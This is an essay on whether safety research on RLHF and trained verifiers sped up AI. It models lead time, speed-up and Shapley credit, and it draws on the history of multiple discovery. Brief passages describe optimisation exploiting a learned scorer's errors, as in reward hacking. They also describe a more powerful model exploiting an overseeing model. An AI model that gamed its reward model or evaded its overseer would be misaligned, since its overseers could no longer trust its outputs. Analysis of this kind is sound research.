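# Did alignment research speed up AI? Simultaneous discovery and capability spillover in RLHF and trained verifiers

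## RLHF, trained verifiers and the question of credit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A group at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, took it up in 2017 as a step towards AI alignment, which means making AI systems that try to do what people want. The method also made those systems more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors who judged the results preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original with 175 billion. The smaller model had also been trained on good example answers, so RLHF was not responsible for the whole improvement, though it fairly clearly contributed.

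A trained verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The gains were large here too. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a verifier improved performance on school arithmetic about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe can object that safety researchers who build tools that make AI more capable may hasten the dangers they hope to avert. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against this kind of criticism. He wrote in the discussion under the post that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". If he is right, the early work only changed when RLHF arrived, and the verdict on that work depends on whether it brought RLHF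 forward by days or by years.

### One arithmetic problem, several answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. GPT-3 learned from a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web, and predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from answering a question correctly.

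The discussion below uses one problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built. A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6, which makes 21 kilograms a day and 147 a week.

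The straightforward way to teach a model to solve such problems is supervised fine-tuning. People write out worked solutions, and further training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of those solutions more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. A model trained this way will produce something that looks like a solution but may be wrong. OpenAI's fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters calculated 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms a week for the shepherds and 2 × 7 = 14 for the bulldogs, and answered 49. The version with 175 billion parameters counted only one dog of each breed and answered 56. Because the model writes one token at a time and has no built-in way to go back, an early mistake usually makes the rest of the solution wrong.

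Cobbe and colleagues addressed this by letting the model try each problem many times and training a second model to choose among the attempts. They first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, briefly on the worked solutions. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, with some randomness so that the solutions differed, and labelled each one right or wrong by checking its final answer against the known one. Then they trained another language model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem is correct. For a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

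Suppose the generator writes just three solutions to the kennel problem. The working below comes from OpenAI's examples, but the scores are invented for illustration.

| Working | Answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 7 = 35; 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 | 49 | 0.06 |
| 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 | 56 | 0.17 |
| 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.92 |

The system keeps the third. Researchers call this best-of-N, because the model generates N answers and the system keeps the one that the scorer ranks highest. When a verifier chose the answer, both sizes of OpenAI's model did return 147.

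If the generator gets the kennel problem right one time in five and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 67% for five attempts and 89% for ten. Picking one of the ten at random would give the right answer only 20% of the time. Using a scorer to pick can raise that to at most 89%, and a poor scorer will raise it only slightly.

Writing 100 solutions takes roughly 100 times as much computation as writing one, and scoring them adds to that. Computation used while a model answers a question, rather than during training, is called test-time compute. Developers can improve performance by increasing either kind. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reviews work which found that performance can rise faster with extra test-time compute than with more training data or a bigger model.

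### A reward model is a verifier with different labels

RLHF uses a learned scorer at a different stage, while the language model is being trained. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained their model in three steps. First, the contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers used for supervised fine-tuning. Second, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The third step was reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point.

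A contractor comparing the first and third solutions to the kennel problem in the table would presumably rank the third higher. After enough such comparisons, and enough reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on them, the language model should write the 147 solution more often on its first attempt. Best-of-N, by contrast, leaves the generator unchanged and requires extra attempts at every question.

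Reward models and verifiers have the same form. Given a problem x and the text y that a language model produced, a reward model r(x, y) returns a single number, and a verifier V(x, y) returns a single number between 0 and 1. They are also built in similar ways. According to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI's researchers made a reward model by removing the last layer of the fine-tuned language model and training the rest to output a score. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier is a language model with a small addition that outputs a score after every token.

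Reward models and trained verifiers differ in where their labels come from and how their scores are used, but researchers have mixed these freely. Cobbe and colleagues point to a 2020 collaborative storytelling system by Nichols and colleagues that generated many continuations and kept the best, as a verifier does, but learned its ranking from human preferences, as a reward model does. By 2023 OpenAI no longer kept the two terms separate. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained verifiers almost exactly as Cobbe's team had, called them reward models, and noted that such models can be used either for reinforcement learning or for searching among finished answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise discusses step-by-step graders of mathematics and models of general human preference under one heading.

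Programmatic checks are related to reward models and trained verifiers but involve no learning. Comparing a final answer with 147 in an answer key, for example, takes a few lines of ordinary code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes learned verifiers from programmatic checks. The distinction matters because a learned scorer can make mistakes that a search for high scores will find. Cobbe and colleagues' smaller verifier chose better solutions as they raised the number of candidates to 400, but worse ones beyond that. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that happen to score well, which a large enough pool will contain. RLHF has the same weakness, since training a model to earn high scores also pushes it towards answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

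People who helped develop reward models for RLHF had most of what they needed to build a verifier, so the history of reward models is relevant to the history of verifiers. This is the main reason people argue about RLHF and trained verifiers together.

### Why two kinds of researcher want verifiers

Checking the kennel problem takes a minute, but most tasks people would like to give a strong AI system are harder to check. Christiano has long treated this as a central difficulty for alignment. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of a podcast on AI risk research, he gave the example of a system that sends email on his behalf. A system that has sent a hundred billion emails may predict far better than he can which message will get a reply, so his opinion of a draft is a weak guide. Infrastructure bills are even harder to judge. Most people could not tell which of two bills would turn out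 better, and a society might want AI help with the decision for that reason.

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines its goal as evaluation methods that still work once models reach broadly human-level performance. Verifiers are attractive here because they extend a limited supply of human judgement. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics, trained a large reward model on the labels, and then used that model instead of people to supervise the training of smaller ones.

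They labelled steps because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. A solution to the kennel problem might multiply 3 shepherds by 7 days to get 21, then multiply by 7 again to get 147, which is correct even though the reasoning is nonsense. An outcome reward model, a verifier that learns from whether whole solutions reach the right answer, would be trained on this solution with the label "correct". A process reward model learns from labels on each step, so the first step would count against the solution. The difference matters for oversight because it determines whether training rewards sound reasoning or only a result that looks right.

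Using verifiers for oversight raises a worry about circularity, because a verifier is itself an AI system, and if nobody can check the work then nobody can easily check the verifier's scores either. *Foundational Challenges* raises a version of this worry, that an overseeing model that is not robustly aligned may bring hidden biases to its oversight or be exploited by a more powerful model. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers avoided the circularity only because every training problem came with a known answer, which real cases of oversight lack.

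Researchers who care about capability want verifiers simply because they help models get more answers right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists verification among techniques that improve a model after its main training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a verifier for mathematical proofs and using it to improve the model that writes them. DeepSeek then used extra verification to label harder proofs and trained the verifier again on those. By September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was describing process reward models as a central part of getting more out of test-time compute.

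The same result can advance both safety and capabilities. Lightman and colleagues found that verifiers trained on step-by-step labels were better at picking correct final answers than verifiers trained on final-answer labels. They also argued that labelling steps was the safer method. Performance lost by using a safer method is usually called an alignment tax. They reported a negative one and welcomed it, because developers adopt safe methods more readily when those methods also work better. Someone who wants AI to slow down may see the same finding as a safety paper explaining how to build a stronger reasoner.

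### Capability spillover and the counterfactual

The second reading is called capability spillover, an increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for safety. Its size is the difference between what happened after RLHF or verifiers were developed and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that work. If Cobbe's team had never trained a verifier, another group might have trained one a few months later. Or nobody might have trained one, and a larger model might have answered 147 at the first attempt.

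An estimate therefore depends on who else would have built the method, and when. There is reason to suspect that others would soon have built verifiers, since Cobbe and colleagues cite concurrent work by Shen and colleagues, who trained a single model both to write and to rank solutions to mathematical word problems.

Assigning credit also requires knowing how much capability depended on the method. A discovery can come years early and change little if a simpler method works nearly as well. For RLHF, the obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning on better examples, and experts disagree about how close it comes to matching RLHF.

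Credit also depends on whether safety aims caused the work. For RLHF on language models this is fairly easy to answer, because OpenAI's Alignment team ran the project that Ouyang and colleagues describe. It is harder to answer for verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues presented theirs as a way to improve mathematical reasoning, though two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also worked on the RLHF paper. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues did give alignment reasons, and their co-authors included Jan Leike, who had been one of the leads on the RLHF project. The shared staff show that ideas could travel between the two efforts, but not that the safety work was necessary. If OpenAI would have trained verifiers anyway, just to solve math problems correctly, then the gain from them is not a spillover from safety research, however large it was.

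## How an earlier discovery becomes an earlier capability

Suppose a safety team is the first to train a verifier, and the verifier makes AI systems more capable. How much the team hastened AI depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. The lead time, L, is how much earlier the team made the discovery than someone else would have. The speed-up, S, is how much earlier AI systems reach a given level of capability because of the discovery.

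### Estimating the lead time

Nobody can observe when others would have made a discovery, because they stop looking once the result is public. An estimate has to start from how many groups were looking and how fast they were working. Economists who study patent races have a simple model for this. According to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), Loury (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) began that literature, in which each firm's breakthrough comes after a random, exponentially distributed wait. This means that a group that has not yet succeeded is as likely to succeed next month as it was in its first month.

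Let λ be a group's rate of success per month, so that it needs 1/λ months on average. The probability that it still has nothing after t months is e^(−λt). If k rival groups work independently at this rate, the probability that all of them still have nothing is e^(−kλt), the same as for a single group working k times as fast. The expected lead is therefore

L = 1/(kλ).

For three rival groups that would each need 24 months on average, L is 24/3 = 8 months. The actual time varies widely around that average. Half the time, at least one of the three succeeds within five and a half months, and about one time in twenty, none succeeds within two years.

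Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, gives a reason to count only the lead. He compares firms in a winner-take-all patent race with a planner who acts for society. A firm values the whole prize, while the planner values only how much sooner the breakthrough arrives than it would have from a rival. With three rivals at 24 months each and a discount rate of 5% a year, a breakthrough made today is worth about 3% of the prize to the planner under Whitmeyer's formula, while the firm that makes it collects the whole prize. The planner welcomes early discoveries, but someone who wants AI to slow down would count the same acceleration as a harm.

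The number of rivals matters most when there are few of them. A second rival cuts the expected lead from 24 months to 12, but a fourth only cuts it from 8 to 6. It is therefore risky to use a single best guess for k. If there is an even chance of one rival or five, using the average of three gives a lead of 8 months, but the expected lead is (24 + 4.8)/2 = 14.4 months.

The model also assumes that rivals work independently and succeed at a constant rate, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI research. Groups read the same papers and wait for the same hardware. If all three rivals needed a stronger language model and would have succeeded in the same month once they had one, the expected lead would be 24 months, the same as with one rival. Projects also get closer to completion over time, so their chance of success doesn't stay constant. If each rival were equally likely to finish at any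 point in the next 48 months, each would still take 24 months on average, but the first of the three would finish after an average of 12 months instead of 8. On the other hand, a rival with a nearly finished paper could reduce the lead to weeks. The historical record of simultaneous discoveries in the next section gives some idea of how often that happens.

A discovery can also come before anyone can use it. OpenAI's work on RLHF, for example, began before GPT-3 existed. Suppose the safety team's discovery is useless for its first six months. In the model with three rivals, there is a 47% chance that no rival catches up in that time, and in that case the expected wait until one does is still 8 months. The expected useful lead is therefore 0.47 × 8, or about 3.8 months.

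### From lead time to speed-up

To get from L to S, we can imagine two curves of AI capability over time, one with the team's discovery and one without. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws similar curves for the value of humanity's whole future and measures a change by the area between them. For capability, the relevant measure is the horizontal gap, the number of months between the dates on which the two curves reach a given height. The size of that gap and how long it lasts depend on how the discovery affects later progress.

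If the discovery is a bottleneck, meaning that no further progress is possible without it, the capability curve without the team's work stays flat for L months and then rises just as the curve with it did. The team's work brings every later capability forward by L months, so S = L. An 8-month lead brings them all forward by 8 months.

Discovering a method earlier brings a capability forward by the same amount of time only if other researchers could do nothing useful without the method. In practice, people keep building faster chips and training bigger models while one technique is missing. When they find it, they can apply it to the better models they have by then and recover much of the lost time.

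Suppose the best score on some test rises by one point a month even without a verifier, and a verifier adds a one-time gain of five points as soon as a group has one. The safety team has a verifier now, and rivals would have had one in 8 months.

- A score 7 points above today's comes after 2 months with the discovery and 7 months without it, so it comes 5 months early.
- A score 11 points above today's comes after 6 months with the discovery. Without it, the score comes after 8 months, when the rivals find the verifier and add its five points to the eight they have gained by other means. That makes it 2 months early.
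- A score 13 or more points above today's comes on the same date either way.

So S depends on the capability, and it is zero for any capability beyond what AI systems can do when the rivals catch up. For example, if others would have matched Cobbe and colleagues' verifier a few months later, the large improvement it brought may not have made the AI systems of 2026 arrive any sooner. For people who worry mainly about systems far stronger than today's, the relevant S is the one for capabilities at that level.

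**Rate effects.** A method can also help researchers make further progress. Suppose it makes progress faster by a fraction r, and rivals would have gone without it for L months. The field gains

S = rL

months of progress at the old rate. If r is 10% and L is 8 months, the gain is 0.8 months, or a little over three weeks. Unlike a one-off gain, this one does not vanish when rivals would have found the method, because from then on both curves rise at the same faster rate and the one with the early discovery is already ahead.

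If everyone keeps the faster rate, the exact gap on the calendar is rL/(1 + r), because the field makes up the missing progress at the new speed. In this example that is 0.73 months instead of 0.8, which hardly matters given how uncertain r is. As r gets very large, the gap approaches L and the method acts as a bottleneck, because the field makes almost no progress until someone finds it.

An 8-month lead can therefore speed up capabilities by 8 months, by 0.8 months or not at all. The kind of gain can matter more than the length of the lead, and it is often harder to establish. DeepSeek alternates between improving its proof-writing model and improving its verifier, which looks more like a rate effect than best-of-N does. But this loop might run out of easy improvements, and it would then amount to a larger one-off gain.

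**Compounding through investment.** Money could make the effect outlast the lead. If a method makes an AI product useful sooner, the product may attract customers and investors sooner, and laboratories can spend that money on computers and staff. Progress is then faster even after rivals have the method. Faster progress may in turn attract more money. If each month of speed-up leads to a further c months by this route, the total is

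S(1 + c + c² + …) = S/(1 − c),

provided that c is less than 1. With c at 0.25, the 0.8 months above become 1.07. With c at 0.5, they become 1.6. If c were 1 or more, the sum would have no limit and any small early discovery would bring AI forward without end, which is a good reason to doubt values that high.

The value of c is hard to estimate. Some of the extra investment only came sooner, since it would have come anyway once another company released a similar product. Laboratories may also be unable to spend the money quickly if chips or power stations are in short supply. A similar loop could occur in research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, modelled the returns to research spending and allowed for a scenario in which research today brings forward a technology, such as advanced AI, that then accelerates research far more than past technologies did. That would raise the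 returns to research, but Open Philanthropy thought that in such a scenario the case for reducing the technology's long-term risks was stronger than the case for speeding it up.

### Whose work to remove

The counterfactual so far removes only one team's discovery. Critics of safety research often imagine removing more than that, and the lead time depends heavily on what one removes.

To see how much, suppose the three rivals are a second safety team in the same laboratory, a safety team elsewhere, and a group that only wants more capable AI, and that each would need 24 months on average. Suppose also that if the discovering team had not written this paper, it would have come across the same idea in another project after 2 months on average. The same arrival model gives these leads.

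| Removed | Who could still make the discovery | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | The same team and all three rivals | 1.6 months |
| The team | All three rivals | 8 months |
| The laboratory | The other safety team and the capabilities group | 12 months |
| All safety-motivated researchers | The capabilities group | 24 months |

All four leads are correct, and each suits a different decision. A researcher wondering whether to publish a result needs the lead for the paper. A funder needs the lead for whatever the grant pays for. Someone asking whether safety research as a whole sped up AI needs the lead in the last row. In this example, using the figure for one paper instead would understate that lead by a factor of 15. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point, in a series of posts on how to prioritise research, that valuing work on a problem requires comparing what one expects with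 and without the extra investment.

Christiano's defence of RLHF was about his own work, and imagining history without that work is a smaller change than imagining it without the wider safety community's. Even if he is right that his work had a small effect, the community as a whole may have had a larger one.

The lead also depends on what the removed safety researchers do instead. If they had become lawyers, the capabilities group would be alone and the expected lead would be 24 months. If they had kept their skills and lost only their interest in safety, many of them might have joined capabilities groups, and one of them might have trained a verifier sooner. In that case, the concern about safety delayed the discovery and the lead is negative. "Without safety research" can mean either scenario, and people who disagree about spillover may be making different assumptions about what these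 researchers would have done.

The rivals might have behaved differently too. In the patent-race models that *Tournaments with a Standard* describes, a firm that invests more can expect to make the discovery sooner. A rival might have invested more in verifiers if no safety team had been ahead of it, which would shorten the lead. Or it might have become interested only because of the team's earlier results, in which case removing the team would also slow the rival and lengthen the lead.

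### When either group would have been enough

In the last row of the table, removing the team that made the discovery delays it by 8 months. Removing only one of the other two safety teams doesn't delay it, because neither of them made the discovery. Removing all three teams delays it by 24 months. The additional 16 months of delay appear only when the teams are removed together, so they can't be attributed to any one team.

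Simultaneous discovery is a case of overdetermination, in which more than one cause would have been enough to produce the result. Suppose two groups, A and B, make the same discovery in the same month, 8 months before anyone else would have. If A had never existed, B would still have made the discovery that month, so A's counterfactual effect is zero. By the same reasoning, B's is also zero. But if neither group had existed, the discovery would have come 8 months later, so their combined effect is 8 months.

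The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way of dividing such a result. Each group is credited with what its arrival would add if the groups joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 8 months and the other adds nothing, so each gets 4 months on average, and the two shares add up to 8.

The measures differ more clearly if we change the example so that B would have made the discovery 2 months after A, with everyone else still 8 months behind A. B alone would bring the discovery forward by 6 months, and adding A would bring it forward by another 2.

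| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8 months | 0 months |
| B, then A | 2 months | 6 months |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 months | 3 months |

Here A's counterfactual effect is 2 months and B's is zero. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, and their joint effect is 8.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for using Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so on a simple counterfactual view neither had any impact, while the Shapley value gives each of them half. He applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people replicate OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and make it freely available, and the damage is done as soon as the first of them does so. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of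 it.

Counterfactual effects can also add up to more than the total benefit. In another of Sempere's examples, two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each has a counterfactual effect of 15 units, and the two effects sum to 30. RLHF on GPT-3 was somewhat similar, since it needed both a training method and a strong language model. Shapley values avoid this double counting because they always sum to the total benefit. They also treat equivalent contributors equally and ignore who came first. Sempere notes that a few properties like these uniquely determine the Shapley value.

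But the shares depend heavily on who counts as a contributor, which the list does not determine. Sempere shows this with a charity whose reminders raise vaccination rates. Treating the Indian government as one contributor gives the charity credit for 250,000 vaccinations. Splitting the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary, cuts that credit to about 45,000, even though nobody has acted differently. Similarly, if A and B make the same discovery in the same month and an analyst decides that B was two laboratories, each able to make it alone, A's share falls from 4 months to 2.7. Any claim about the safety community's share of the credit for verifiers would also depend on how the analyst divides people into groups.

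Shared credit causes a more serious problem when people use it to decide what to do. Suppose B has finished its verifier and will certainly publish this week. A has one too, but is considering dropping the project because it does not want to be responsible for 4 months of faster AI progress. Dropping it would not slow AI down at all, and A would lose whatever the project was worth for safety. Defenders of Shapley values can reply that B's choice is now fixed, so A is the only remaining contributor and its Shapley value equals its counterfactual effect, which is zero. This reply gives the right answer, but it depends on first working out whose choices are still open, which is the difficult part of the problem.

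Counterfactual reasoning can mislead A and B when neither has decided whether to go ahead. If each assumes that the other will, each correctly calculates that its own work makes no difference, yet together they bring the discovery forward by 8 months. The philosopher Derek Parfit once thought that such cases show we must consider the effects of what we do together, but in *What We Together Do* (1988) he withdrew the claim and wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". A can avoid appealing to them here by asking how its choice would affect B's. If B would hold back whenever A did, A's own counterfactual effect is the full 8 months, which gives A a reason to hold back that does not depend on sharing credit. If B would go ahead regardless, holding back would not delay the discovery.

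For a group deciding what to work on, the counterfactual effect is the right measure, as long as it includes the group's influence on others. Several groups that can make a decision together should look at their joint effect. Shapley values are suited instead to dividing praise or blame for something that has already happened. In a discussion of *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, which separates an idea's total impact from its incremental value, one commenter argued that total impact, which ignores the counterfactual, is more relevant in most contexts. That seems right for someone studying how discoveries get made, because a group that came second by a month was probably doing much the same things well. But whether alignment research sped up AI is a question about a joint effect. In the example of A and B, that effect is 8 months if the discovery was a bottleneck and less if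 it was not, regardless of how the two groups divide the credit.

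## What simultaneous discovery shows about replaceability

Two or more groups quite often reach the same result independently at about the same time, which sociologists call multiple discovery. The historical record supports the conclusion that more than one group usually pursues an idea that looks important in advance, but it doesn't show how far behind the first group the others were. Many sociologists have drawn the stronger conclusion that individual discoverers hardly matter. If nearly every discovery had a second discoverer close behind the first, then RLHF and trained verifiers probably did too, and safety researchers brought them forward by very little, but the record doesn't establish that premise.

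### The case for inevitable discovery

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the classic list of 148 multiples in a 1922 article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" According to Allport's (1924) summary, Ogburn argued in *Social Change* that a culture gives inventors the materials and concepts they need, which makes inventions not only possible but inevitable.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, Merton (1961) drew on a collection that the economist Carolyn Stein puts at 264 cases to propose that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, singletons, the discoveries that only one person makes, need explaining, and Merton explained them as multiples that the first publication had cut short. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his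 death and were made again independently by other scientists. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also argued that scientists would not worry so much about being first unless somebody else was usually close.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions are in dispute for RLHF and verifiers because safety researchers may have supplied some of the tools and much of the attention.

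Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, applied this literature to patent law. He argued that two or more teams independently invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, including technologies now credited to a lone genius. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day. At least eight people, including Robert Fulton, developed steamboats. Lemley also cites evidence that 90 to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors, not copiers.

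He gives several reasons to expect this pattern. Inventors respond to the same demand and start from the same published knowledge. Most inventions are small steps, so everyone who has taken one step can take the next. A sudden change in supply can also make an idea practical for everyone at once, as cheaper, longer-lasting batteries would for portable devices. A much stronger language model could have done the same for verifiers.

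### How many multiples chance would produce

Multiples would also turn up if discovery were largely a matter of luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton both compared multiples with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of making it happen. If an idea attracts μ discoverers on average, the probability that exactly n people find it is

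P(n) = e^(−μ) μ^n / n!

If 1,000 ideas have an average of one discoverer each, the formula gives 368 ideas that nobody finds, 368 that one person finds, and 264 that several people find. (The match with Merton's 264 cases is a coincidence.) Of the 632 ideas that somebody finds, 264, or 42%, are multiples.

A discoverer has a 63% chance of sharing an idea with someone else, which is higher than the 42% calculated for ideas. The 1,000 ideas have 1,000 discoverers in total, of whom 368 are the only discoverer of their idea and 632 share theirs. The percentage is higher for discoverers because an idea with four discoverers counts once among the ideas but four times among the discoverers.

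The 63% is the chance that someone else has also found what a researcher has just found, and the 42% is the chance that a known discovery picked at random had a second discoverer. Both depend heavily on the average, which nobody knows.

| Average discoverers per idea | Ideas nobody finds | Found ideas that are multiples | Discoverers with company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
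| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

In the middle row, multiples are very common, yet more than a third of the ideas go undiscovered. A long list of multiples therefore doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable, because many good ideas could still depend on one person or never occur to anyone.

Using one average for every idea is also unrealistic, because some ideas are much more attractive than others. Suppose half of all ideas average 0.1 discoverers each and the other half average 1.9. The overall average is still one, but now 81% of discoverers make the same discovery as someone else, because nearly all of them are working on the popular ideas. 90% of the unpopular ideas go undiscovered. We can't say how replaceable a particular discovery was without knowing which kind of idea it was.

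The model also leaves out time. A second discoverer who arrives after a week counts the same as one who arrives after twenty years, so even with a perfect estimate of μ, we could not calculate a lead time without something like the arrival model in the previous section.

### Problems with the lists

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton looked specifically for multiple discoveries, so their lists establish only that multiple discovery is possible, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence. To estimate how common it is, they would also have had to count the discoveries that had only one discoverer, which they did not attempt.

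Merton would presumably reply that the missing second discoverers gave up when they saw the first paper. That surely happens, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because a second discovery confirms the claim and the absence of one doesn't count against it. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* raises a related problem, which is that hindsight can make a chain of coincidences look inevitable.

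Whether a discovery was simultaneous depends on what counts as the same discovery. Critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas's list for being imprecise about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine. Lemley's examples have the same weakness. By his own account, Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a light bulb that Sawyer and Man had developed. The number of inventors depends on whether the invention is electric light, which had many, or the bamboo filament, which had one. *Do Simultaneous Inventors Benefit Society Equally?* (IPBiz, 2016) objects that Lemley treats simultaneous inventions as interchangeable when they were not. *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (Howells and Katznelson, 2011) disputes his facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others.

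Whether trained verifiers count as a simultaneous discovery also depends on how broadly they are described. The storytelling system that Nichols and colleagues built in 2020 fits the description "a model that learns to rank a language model's outputs" but not "a model trained to judge solutions to mathematical word problems". For estimating a speed-up, the sensible test is whether the rival's version would have given AI systems roughly the same gain in capability. A method can pass this test even if it looks quite different on paper, and having the same name doesn't guarantee that it will.

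The most serious problem here is that the discoverers may not be independent. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley himself describes inventors as "both building on and racing against each other". Merton thought that scientists who work far apart make the same discovery because the same social and intellectual forces act on them. Neither copied the other, but the Poisson model needs the stronger condition that one person's success is uncorrelated with another's. Lemley refers readers who want a more sceptical interpretation of the history to the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, who published two papers on multiples in 1983. One of the papers tested a theory that explains multiples through communication between scientists. Communication can produce a near-simultaneous result, when two groups read the same preprint, or prevent one, when the slower group hears that it has lost.

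Simultaneous discovery by two laboratories is good evidence that each was replaceable, but it is no evidence that the earlier safety research they both built on was. If two laboratories each trained a verifier in the same month, and both adapted the idea from reward models for RLHF, removing either laboratory would have changed little. But if safety researchers had never developed reward models, both verifiers might have come much later.

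### How often rivals get there first

Studies that search a whole field for duplicates give better evidence than studies that start with known duplicates. In an early example that Clancy describes, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966. Of these, 63% said that another scientist had published their result first at least once. Only 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. Clancy reasons that if respondents were halfway through on average, the risk was about 2.5% per project.

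Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, had much better data. They studied structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these scientists to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that keeps it secret until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein could therefore see completed projects that had not yet been published, including some that never were. They counted a race whenever a second team had deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public, so the second team could not have copied the released structure.

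Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, whereas structural biologists in their survey had guessed 59%.

Other methods give lower figures, partly because they miss more cases. Bikard looks for "idea twins" to study how different environments shape the same idea. He treats two papers as twins if later papers frequently cite them together in the same parentheses. Clancy reports that this method found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, or less than 0.1% of papers. As Hill and Stein note, it cannot find rivals who abandoned their project or whose paper went largely uncited. The twins are therefore much less useful for estimating how often ideas have twins than for Bikard's original purpose. Patent records give a similarly low rate. The United States used to settle disputes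 between people who claimed the same invention, and Clancy estimates that these affected about 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea altogether, assuming a 2 to 3% chance each year that somebody else would publish it. After twenty years, there would still be a 54 to 67% chance that nobody had published it, so its publication would be far from inevitable.

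But the calculation is probably too pessimistic for proteins. Hill and Stein estimate a team's risk of being scooped at 2.9%, but that covers only the few months between deposit and release. If the same risk continued all year, the annual risk would be 6% to 16%, and the chance of nobody solving the structure within twenty years would be 3% to 31%. This also treats all proteins alike, and neglected ones could go unsolved for far longer.

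The risk is higher for important work. Clancy notes that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein likewise find that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. Clancy calculates that if a discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it within twenty years drops to 12%. He concludes that there is plenty of redundancy for major discoveries but not for minor ones. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are vulnerable, since few people look for them.

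Even if others would have made a discovery within twenty years, the first group to make it may have had a long lead. Under the arrival model, a 10% annual chance that a rival succeeds means an average wait of about nine and a half years. The example in the previous section, with three rivals and an 8-month lead, requires a 78% chance that one of them succeeds within a year. Estimating a lead of only a few weeks or months for RLHF or verifiers therefore assumes much stronger competition than any of these studies found on average. That assumption may well be right for a fast-growing field with large rewards, but it needs evidence about the particular rivals, not just a general belief in multiple discovery.

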